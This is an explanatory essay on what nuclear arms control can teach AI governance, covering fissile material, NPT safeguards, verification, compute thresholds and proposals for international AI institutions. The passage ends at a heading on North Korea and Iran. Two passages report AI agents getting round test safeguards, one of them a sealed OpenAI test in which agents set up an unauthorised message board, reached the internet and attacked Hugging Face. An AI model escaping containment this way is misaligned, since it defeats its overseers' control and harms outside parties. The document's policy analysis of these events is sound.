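# What nuclear arms control can and cannot teach AI governance: openness, adaptable institutions and distrust between rivals

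## How nuclear weapons came under rules, and what AI rules would cover

Nuclear arms control is the set of treaties, inspections and standing bodies through which states try to limit who has nuclear weapons, how many they have and what they do with them. The first proposals date from 1946, the year after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and most of the treaties and institutions were created between 1957 and the early 1990s. AI governance is far younger. It consists of some national and regional laws, export controls on computer chips and many company policies, and no treaty yet caps how powerful an AI system anyone may build. People who want such a cap often cite nuclear arms control as evidence that governments can restrain a dangerous technology while competing over it. Whether that evidence applies to AI depends on physical and legal details of both technologies.

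### What a bomb requires

A nuclear weapon needs a workable design and some kilograms of fissile material, either plutonium or enriched uranium. When neutrons strike atoms of this material, the atoms split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. If enough material is close enough together, this chain reaction grows uncontrollably.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element, differing in its number of neutrons) that a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is slow and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so plants have to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, nowadays by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges.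 A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 percent upward, and bomb makers usually want 90 percent or more.

A country that makes its own reactor fuel, at 4 percent uranium-235, has already done most of the sorting needed to reach 90 percent, though those percentages suggest otherwise. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and loses none of the 7. To reach 4 percent, it would have to remove about 825 of the other 993 atoms, since 7 is 4 percent of 175. To get from there to 90 percent, it would have to remove only about 167 more. CFR Education's *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* makes the same point without the arithmetic, and explains why analysts watch "breakout time", the time a state with a working enrichment plant would need to produce enough weapons-grade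 uranium for one bomb.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors make it when uranium in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Weapons-grade plutonium is more than 93 percent plutonium-239, compared with roughly 76 percent for plutonium from ordinary power reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists says power-reactor plutonium can also be used in bombs, contrary to a common claim. Even a weapon that fizzled could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and a state with advanced weapons skills could avoid the fizzle.

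Designing a nuclear weapon is easier than obtaining the highly enriched uranium or plutonium it requires. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, a method its builders trusted enough to use without a full test. Plutonium calls for implosion, in which explosives squeeze a sphere of metal evenly from all sides. Implosion is harder to engineer, but the basic physics has been public for decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the shortage of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons, and IPFM's *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008), written by an international panel of independent experts, describes producing it as the most difficult step.

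The rules therefore apply to the material, which is heavy and radioactive and comes from a small number of large plants. Inspectors can weigh it, but outsiders have only a limited ability to check what a country declares. The world held about 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2024, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Inspectors also can't tell a plant's purpose from its machinery, because operators can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make bomb material.

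### The nuclear rules from 1946 to 2026

The rules came piecemeal, and the first attempt failed.

- 1946: The United States proposed international control of dangerous nuclear activity (the Baruch Plan), the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first, and neither plan went through.
- 1957: The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came into being, four years after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, to spread civilian nuclear technology and to check that it stayed civilian.
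- 1963: The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal.
- 1968: States began to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970.
- 1972: The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and restricted missile defences, the first in a line of two-party treaties that later brought actual cuts.
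- February 2026: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired with no successor.

The IAEA came twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT came twenty-three years after it. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson argue for learning from nuclear governance, but they concede that rules for AI cannot wait that long.

The central treaty, the NPT, is an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear industries. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* lists 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea announced its withdrawal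 in 2003, and all four have nuclear weapons.

Many states without nuclear weapons think the five nuclear powers have taken the benefits of this bargain without keeping their side of it. Disputes over this, and lately over Iran and the Middle East, have made the treaty's five-yearly reviews difficult. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

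The treaties between the big powers are in worse shape. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) adds that their three countries, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue of this sort since 2010, and that it has produced nothing tangible on arms control.

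### Two kinds of verification

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. In the nuclear field, the word covers two quite different activities, and Panda (2026) complains in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI switch freely between them. Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote the essay with James McKeon, who also has a nuclear background.

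The IAEA uses accounting and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. The government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then compare these records with the material itself by counting and weighing items and taking samples. They also leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

Two quantities define how much diverted material inspectors aim to detect, and how quickly. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. "Detection time" is the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The IAEA's standard goal is about a month for fresh material that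 could go more or less directly into a bomb, and about a year for material that would first need enrichment or time in a reactor. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own plutonium, but they can make it likely that others find out before the bomb is ready.

Ordinary safeguards cover what a state declares. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, also lets inspectors look for undeclared activity, and most NPT members have signed an agreement based on it.

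The other activity takes place between rivals who both have nuclear weapons and mean to keep some of them. Two governments agree on a limit, say on missile launchers or the size of underground tests, and write a protocol that sets out what each may look at. Each side then judges the other's compliance for itself, with no agency to rule on it. The evidence comes from its own satellites and sensors, which the treaties call "national technical means", and from whatever visits the protocol allows.

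Panda and McKeon stress that verification takes no single form. The INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, allowed extremely intrusive inspection. The monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty works entirely from a distance, using a worldwide network of instruments to detect explosions. They add that politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology in both kinds of verification.

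Confusing the two kinds of verification leads to proposals that would miss their target, such as an "IAEA for AI" that faithfully copied the original. The IAEA inspects states that have given up nuclear weapons. In the five recognised nuclear powers it applies safeguards only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements, and in India, Israel and Pakistan only to specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It has never had the job of limiting anyone's arsenal. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, are both among the five recognised nuclear powers, so a faithful copy would focus its inspections on the countries that matter least for AI. A limit that bound the United States and China would need the second kind of verification, or some new mixture.

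### How a frontier model comes into being

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Making one takes thousands of specialised chips, a very large amount of text and other data, and algorithms, the mathematical procedures for learning from that data.

A language model begins as a huge collection of numbers set more or less at random. During the training run, engineers feed it stretches of text, and for each one the model predicts the next word or word fragment. The training algorithm measures the error and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of fragments, the predictions are good enough that the model can write, translate and program. Further training then rewards answers that human raters or automatic tests mark as good, such as computer code that runs correctly. The final numbers are called the model weights.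 Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

"Compute" refers both to the chips and to the amount of calculation they do. For the first and longest-established part of training there is a rule of thumb:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of text fragments and *C* the number of arithmetic operations. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand top-end chips from 2023, each doing some 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about eighteen days. A compute threshold is an amount of training calculation above which a rule applies. Lawmakers like to use this number because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses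 "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. However, the formula leaves out the later rounds of training, which have grown.

All that effort produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Unlike stealing plutonium, copying the weights leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Some developers deliberately release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and no one can recall the copies afterwards.

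Private companies do most AI development, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. In the 1940s, the American government ran the atomic bomb project from the start and could order precautions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington, compares the cost of the Manhattan Project, under $50 billion, with more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres. The government now has limited means of steering AI development, and participants at the meeting suggested that it rely on existing corporate and liability law.

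A rule could take hold at several points between the chip factory and the user, and some of these have a recognisable nuclear counterpart.

| Where a rule takes hold | What it could require | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences, registers of owners | Export controls on centrifuges and reactor parts |
| Training runs | Notice to a regulator, outside checks or a ceiling above a compute threshold | Safeguards at enrichment plants |
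| Weights | Protection against theft, permission before publication | Guarding and accounting for plutonium |
| Release | Safety tests before customers get access | Licensing of a power reactor |
| Use | Bans on particular applications, checks on customers | Test bans, loosely |

AI rules most resemble nuclear rules when they cover hardware. Backovsky and Bryson observe that AI runs on physical machines, and that American export controls on advanced chips already resemble those on certain nuclear equipment. The likeness is weaker for models. A reactor licence covers one machine at one site, while a released model may have millions of users. The Federation of American Scientists' participants also thought a much wider range of people could misuse AI than could misuse fissile material, even with safeguards in place. Data and algorithms are hard to regulate because, like the physics of the bomb,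 they are information that a great many people already have.

### Who makes the comparison

Some heads of leading AI companies have pointed to nuclear regulators as models for governing AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI and that a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could coordinate the work, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). He had earlier suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the domestic agency that oversees American nuclear plants. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the IAEA as a guide, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

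Dario Amodei of Anthropic recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff, has compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, and likens the most powerful models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. These examples come from a 2026 essay by Panda and Chris LaRoche, which also lists the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, among the officials who draw the same parallel. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs* gives a Russian version of the essay.

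UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported. So far, the General Assembly has set up only an international scientific panel and a forum for governments to talk, neither of which has inspectors.

These speakers are asking for different things. Those who want "an IAEA for AI" are calling for restraint under international supervision, while Washington's favourite nuclear reference, the Manhattan Project, is a call for speed. President Trump and the Department of Energy have repeatedly spoken of American AI development as "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to the blurb for *The ‘AI as Nuclear Weapons’ Obsession*, an episode of the Angry Planet podcast with Panda.

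The part AI should play in the systems that command nuclear weapons is a separate question, though it is often discussed under the same heading. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) describes a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in a decision to launch, but no agreed definition of what that means in practice. This question is about keeping AI out of the controls of nuclear weapons, and it would need an answer even if the two technologies had nothing else in common.

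There are three main positions on the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. Backovsky and Bryson, like many who call for an IAEA for AI, hold that the nuclear regime is among the most successful cases of governing a new technology and that AI institutions should adopt its main structural features. The AI Frontiers essay holds that a general-purpose technology differs so fundamentally from a nuclear one that policy built on the analogy starts from a mistake. The middle position is to study the nuclear record for methods and warnings without copying its institutions. This view fits the Federation of American Scientists' verdict of "informative and incomplete" and also draws on *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that use the comparison.

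## The case for building AI institutions on the nuclear model

People who want to model AI institutions on nuclear ones rarely claim that the two technologies work alike. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Chips for Peace* (2024), grants that AI differs from nuclear technology in many ways, but proposes a system loosely based on the nuclear one. He thinks both technologies pose the same political problem for governments. The argument has four premises: AI could do catastrophic harm, the same systems serve civil and military ends, nobody can hold back alone for long, and advanced AI needs a scarce physical input that governments can control.

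### The four premises

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, is concerned about two possible catastrophes. A model might help someone through the practical problems of making a pathogen, where people who know the theory but lack experience can fail. People might also lose control of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. In 2024 he presented both as risks of future systems, and noted that existing models had given testers at the research institute RAND little help in planning a simulated biological attack. Loss of control looks less hypothetical now. The 22 leaders who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cited recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and breaking into real-world systems. The break-ins were failures of control, though not catastrophic ones.

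Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, illustrate AI's mixture of civil and military uses with the example of a small drug company that used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours the software had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and many that it rated as far deadlier. These were computer predictions, and the molecules were not synthesised. Almost all modern AI systems rely on the same learning methods, so the three scholars expect any sufficiently capable one to have military uses too. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, argues that nuclear specialists are used to technology with both kinds of use. He points to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, as a parallel for trade in AI.

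The claim that nobody can hold back alone comes from game theory. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect AI development to be close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, and all end up worse off than if everyone had been careful. Professional norms might be enough if developers only needed to settle on a common practice, but the usual remedy for a prisoner's dilemma is the threat of retaliation in the next round. The researchers doubt that this threat would work here, because a side that cheated successfully once might gain a lead so large that no one could retaliate.

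OpenAI paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September 2026, and in November it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI*. The pause shows that a company can hold back alone, at least for a while. OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals had to slow down, so there is reason to treat its argument with some caution.

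AI's physical input is chips. When O'Keefe wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands could supply. He wants the United States and its allies to use their control of this supply chain much as nuclear rules rely on control of highly enriched uranium.

### Four proposals

The main proposals differ most in how much they ask of the leading powers.

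| Proposal | Who would join | What they would give up | What they would get | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | Developers above a threshold, and in time their governments | Freedom to build and release the most powerful models without outside checks | The same checks on rivals, and no licences or audits below the threshold | An international authority |
| Chips for Peace | The United States and its democratic allies, then most states that accept the terms | Some freedom to set their own frontier AI rules, and part of the gains if they are rich | Access to chips and models, plus aid for poorer members | National regulators, under the eye of inspectors and other members |
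| NPT+ | A few leading powers as insiders, other states as outsiders | Outsiders forgo the most advanced AI, insiders accept norms of use | Outsiders get access to services and compensation, insiders keep their lead | The leading powers, largely through export controls |
| International ownership | Ideally all states | National and private control of the most advanced AI | A share in a common project and an end to the race | The international body that owns the project |

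### An IAEA for AI

The best-known proposal is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, test them against safety standards, restrict how widely developers released them and demand audits. Each country would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. Companies would first adopt some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them.

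This agency would be much stronger than the real IAEA, which has no power to limit how many reactors a country runs. The three OpenAI leaders didn't explain what would happen to a government that turned the inspectors away, or what a country with no frontier developer would gain by joining.

Emery-Xu and colleagues see a further difficulty, having found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not qualify, because its leading members already had nuclear weapons, which served them better. The treaty also has no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

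Altman's later proposals are looser. In his Delhi speech, according to NDTV, he spoke of coordination by a body that could respond quickly to changing circumstances. In November 2026, he and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. The first limit would depend on whether developers can still reliably monitor what a model does, and the limits could move as safeguards improved. The proposal keeps the 2023 idea of a threshold but ties it to evidence of control.

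### Chips for Peace and NPT+

O'Keefe borrowed his title from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under his proposal, members would make three commitments. They would regulate frontier AI at home under common safety standards and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also keep high-risk AI from non-members through export controls, better protection of model weights, and perhaps technical locks on AI chips. These commitments support one another, since shared benefits compensate states for accepting the rules and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them.

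O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international regulator run their AI industries. A central organisation would therefore write the standards, and each government would put them into national law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would also assess one another, as happens in the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and so lose access to frontier chips and software.

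O'Keefe writes that Chips for Peace works best while private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. Governments might be less strict with systems they built for their own security. If China learned to make top-end chips, expulsion would also lose much of its force, and O'Keefe writes that the plan would then be much weaker unless it admitted China.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the name NPT+ for a ban on spreading advanced AI beyond a few leading powers, combined with norms of use among those powers and compensation for everyone else. The leading powers might agree to it because it would require little of them, and powerful states tend to support rules that protect their lead. Members of a small club can also monitor each other through ordinary espionage, and tracking chips across a border is less intrusive than checking how people use them inside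 a country. Cheating matters less, too, because the tenth state to acquire a bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first. The three scholars consider NPT+ the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent for military technologies of this importance.

But NPT+ does little to make the leading powers careful. This might be tolerable if the race slowed down by itself. The nuclear arms race did, because extra warheads added little once each superpower was sure it could strike back after an attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues say nobody knows whether the gains from more advanced AI will level off in the same way. If they don't, NPT+ would reduce the number of countries taking dangerous risks but wouldn't stop the remaining ones from taking them.

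### International ownership

The most radical proposal revives the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, the American study that preceded the failed Baruch Plan. The report concluded that a system relying on inspection offered "no prospect of security". It predicted endless disputes over which nuclear work was acceptable, so it recommended that an international authority control the dangerous activity itself, including uranium mines.

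Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a version in which an international body would control the supply of advanced chips, and nobody could build the most powerful AI without it. Inspectors would no longer have to judge the purpose of each national training run, because states would lack the means to carry one out. If large AI projects keep extending their lead over small ones, a joint project might also get so far ahead that others would see no point in competing. Nuclear technology had no strong tendency to favor large projects in this way.

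One state or group of states could capture the body and shut out everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss two precautions against this. Training runs could require digital keys from several governments, giving each a veto. The body could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a similar but smaller scheme, a single leading laboratory that both governments would back.

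Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to know whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible.

### What poorer states would get

The model is the exchange Eisenhower proposed before the NPT existed, in which states would receive civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, a series that Hatz co-wrote, credits this exchange with helping to create the IAEA and norms of nuclear cooperation. The exchange also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. According to the series, it would be difficult to repeat for AI, which has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, so it is hard to say exactly what a state should renounce in return for the benefits.

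O'Keefe lists several things that poorer members might choose from:

- subsidised access to frontier models
- help in adapting models to local needs
- computing capacity reserved for running them
- training and other support for a domestic industry
- cash

Emery-Xu and colleagues favour access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers and receive answers without getting the weights. In this respect, AI might suit the exchange better than nuclear technology does, because a supplier can cut off an API at once, whereas a country that imports a reactor still has it after leaving a treaty. For this reason, O'Keefe warns against sharing chips or weights that a state could keep after breaking the agreement.

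Yet the same control makes the offer less attractive. A country whose hospitals and tax office ran on a foreign model would depend on the supplier's goodwill every day. Some American advisers openly aim for this kind of dependence. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, recommended supporting access to useful AI applications so that other countries would want less frontier computing power of their own.

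Critics object that a club of this kind would preserve the present hierarchy, in which a few countries make the rules for the rest. Emery-Xu and colleagues largely accept this criticism of NPT+, saying that it would entrench the divide between great and small powers and that this is probably unavoidable. They reply that guaranteed access to the economic benefits would soften the division, and that the high cost of AI has already left small countries at the mercy of large ones, even without a treaty. O'Keefe would give the likely recipients a leading role in deciding what the benefits should be. He acknowledges that some people in the Global South feel the nuclear programmes fell short of their promises.

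The long-running complaints about the NPT's disarmament promise make the first reply less reassuring. NPT+ offers compensation and norms of use but has no counterpart to that promise, so on paper outsiders would get less than the NPT gave them in 1968.

The United States came close to creating such an order through export rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a rule due to take effect in May 2025 would have sorted every country into one of three groups for access to advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights. A few close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes would have received nothing, and a large group would have fallen in between. A Hudson Institute commentary noted that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO members, were among those that objected. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal before it took effect.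 Unlike NPT+, the rule was not a negotiated exchange, but the objections showed that even friendly states quickly resent a lower rank.

### Official support in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, the idea of an international agency had gained official support, mostly from countries without leading AI developers. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, listed nuclear weapons among the global risks that governments had already managed and urged them to do the same for AI. Four days later, the signatories of the call from Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds.

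The 22 signatories at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the Netherlands, which matters because it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and defines no thresholds. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally prefers a body like the IAEA within the UN but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects it merely for being a UN body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

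Critics of exclusion can still be open to an agency. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complained that, apart from government representatives, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke when the Security Council discussed AI in September. It still said the Council should have considered the Finnish and Norwegian proposal.

The American government had been moving in another direction. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled Vice President Vance's effort a year earlier to turn the international conversation "from safety to opportunity". Washington can still attract partners. Israel and Qatar joined an American-led, AI-related framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). This fits O'Keefe's view that American leadership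 can hold a coalition together, though it doesn't show whether members would accept his safety rules.

France launched a separate appeal, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that supported independent evaluations and better reporting of incidents. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). President Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles before selling in participating markets. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that aviation standards already spread this way, because the United States bars airlines that don't meet its standards. They think the method could work for civilian AI but would not stop a military race.

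Macron made his argument in a video message to a summit that the UN co-hosted in Barbados. At the summit, Guterres asked governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This was a more modest request than his earlier proposal for an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and he was due to leave office at the end of December.

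## The case that the nuclear model misleads

In the AI Frontiers essay against the nuclear framework, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn argue that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical rules. Their main reason is that the two technologies differ so much. Panda and LaRoche add that the nuclear regime achieved less than its admirers suppose. Other critics worry that talk of bombs and Manhattan Projects itself encourages a race. These sceptics disagree about how dangerous AI is, so their arguments lead to quite different policies.

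### A general technology in private hands

Nuclear fission has two main uses, weapons and power stations, and power stations supply less than a tenth of the world's energy. Horowitz and Kahn expect most uses of AI to be commercial, and they expect even armed forces to use much of it for jobs such as logistics and maintenance. A rule on general-purpose models could therefore affect almost every industry, while a rule on uranium burdens only one. Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI isn't a weapon merely because it might help someone build one. They note that having more physics PhDs also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb, yet nobody regulates degrees like arms. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a physicist takes years to train, while a developer can offer the same model to millions of people overnight.

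Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members supply nuclear technology to states that want energy and withhold it from states that want weapons. A cartel works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn think no AI input meets that condition, because the present concentration of chip-making is temporary. They also argue that even if chip controls worked, freely available models slightly behind the best may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, in which case controlling the leading companies would not affect most of the important uses. This is a serious objection to any plan for preventing misuse, but it has less force against plans to prevent loss of control if that danger comes mainly from the most capable systems.

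*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives a different reason why private ownership matters. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that other people may use to harm millions. But a president answers to voters, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas a chief executive answers to investors. Gibbons therefore finds the comparison useful as a warning about leaving such decisions to one person, but it fails because AI companies have no equivalent checks.

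She sees the same gap in what the American military calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. AI companies, by contrast, make their money by distributing their product quickly and widely. Her War on the Rocks article describes a failure of surety in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sealed computing environment on a task its designers believed impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They then got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed. Nuclear security has to prevent theft, but it doesn't have to account for the material itself planning a way out.

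Gibbons concludes that AI may need nuclear-grade protection and that nobody knows whether this is possible. Horowitz and Kahn think it is still uncertain whether AI's contribution to weapons of mass destruction is a real or hypothetical danger, and they consider ordinary standards more suitable. What both sides say about how AI differs from nuclear technology does not settle whether a government should regulate AI more strictly or less.

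### Value by degrees

A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that even a crude one transforms its position in the world. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran as evidence of how much other states will do to prevent a first bomb. The value of engines, aircraft carriers and electricity depends instead on their quality and quantity. If AI is like these technologies, a non-proliferation treaty would have no equivalent of a first bomb to forbid, and a country using last year's models would already have much of the benefit.

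Nuclear history is less binary than this. Other governments reacted to Iran's uranium enrichment for two decades, even though Iran had no bomb. A single weapon on an exposed airfield also gives a state less security than a force that could survive a surprise attack.

Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human abilities, might give its creator a lasting lead and so have a binary effect, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's leaders had such a system in mind in their 2023 proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*. The two camps are therefore largely talking about different systems. Horowitz and Kahn describe current AI, while their opponents want institutions to be ready for a system that may never arrive.

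### Why so few states have the bomb

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine do. Panda and LaRoche go through the countries that tried or considered building a bomb and mostly find causes for the difference other than the nuclear regime, though the regime's admirers tend to credit it.

| States | What happened | Main cause, according to Panda and LaRoche |
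|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Taiwan | Dropped early programmes | American pressure, backed by security guarantees, market access and the threat of losing military support |
| Iraq, Syria | Lost their programmes | Israeli air strikes |
| Libya | Gave up its programme | Long American and British pressure |
| Sweden, Switzerland | Decided against the bomb | Cost |
| Argentina, Brazil | Ended their programmes | Democratic governments that wanted regional cooperation |
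| South Africa | Built six warheads, then dismantled them | The end of apartheid and new priorities at home and abroad |
| India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Built the bomb and kept it | Determination and the ability to withstand outside pressure |

The list makes it hard to give the NPT sole credit, but the treaty may still have made a difference. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, while Washington was pressing it to abandon its nuclear weapons programme. The treaty gave Washington something definite to demand, and inspections let outsiders check whether South Korea complied.

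Air strikes also explain less of the Iraqi case than the essay implies. After Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret enrichment effort, although it belonged to the NPT and received regular inspections. The IAEA learned the extent of this work only after the Gulf War of 1991, a failure that ranks among its worst. Its inspectors then dismantled what remained of the program, which was one of the agency's clearer successes.

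Kennedy's warning is a poor baseline in any case, since he was describing a danger he hoped to avert. A better test is how fast the bomb spread. Six states built it in the 23 years before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. In the 58 years since, four more have built it (India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), and South Africa gave its weapons up. The pace fell to about a quarter of its earlier rate, even as many more countries became rich and skilled enough to try. Something restrained them, though these numbers don't show how much was due to the treaty and how much to alliances, costs and threats.

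Arsenals also shrank, from around 70,000 warheads worldwide in the mid-1980s to 12,241 across the nine nuclear-armed states in January 2025. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites a Stockholm research institute for the 2025 figure.

The absence of nuclear war is harder to credit to anyone. Panda and LaRoche recall that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American spy plane also strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Eighty-one years without nuclear war are compatible with a bad system as well as an excellent one. If the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding war for all 81 years would have been 0.99⁸¹, or about 44 percent.

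### North Korea and Iran

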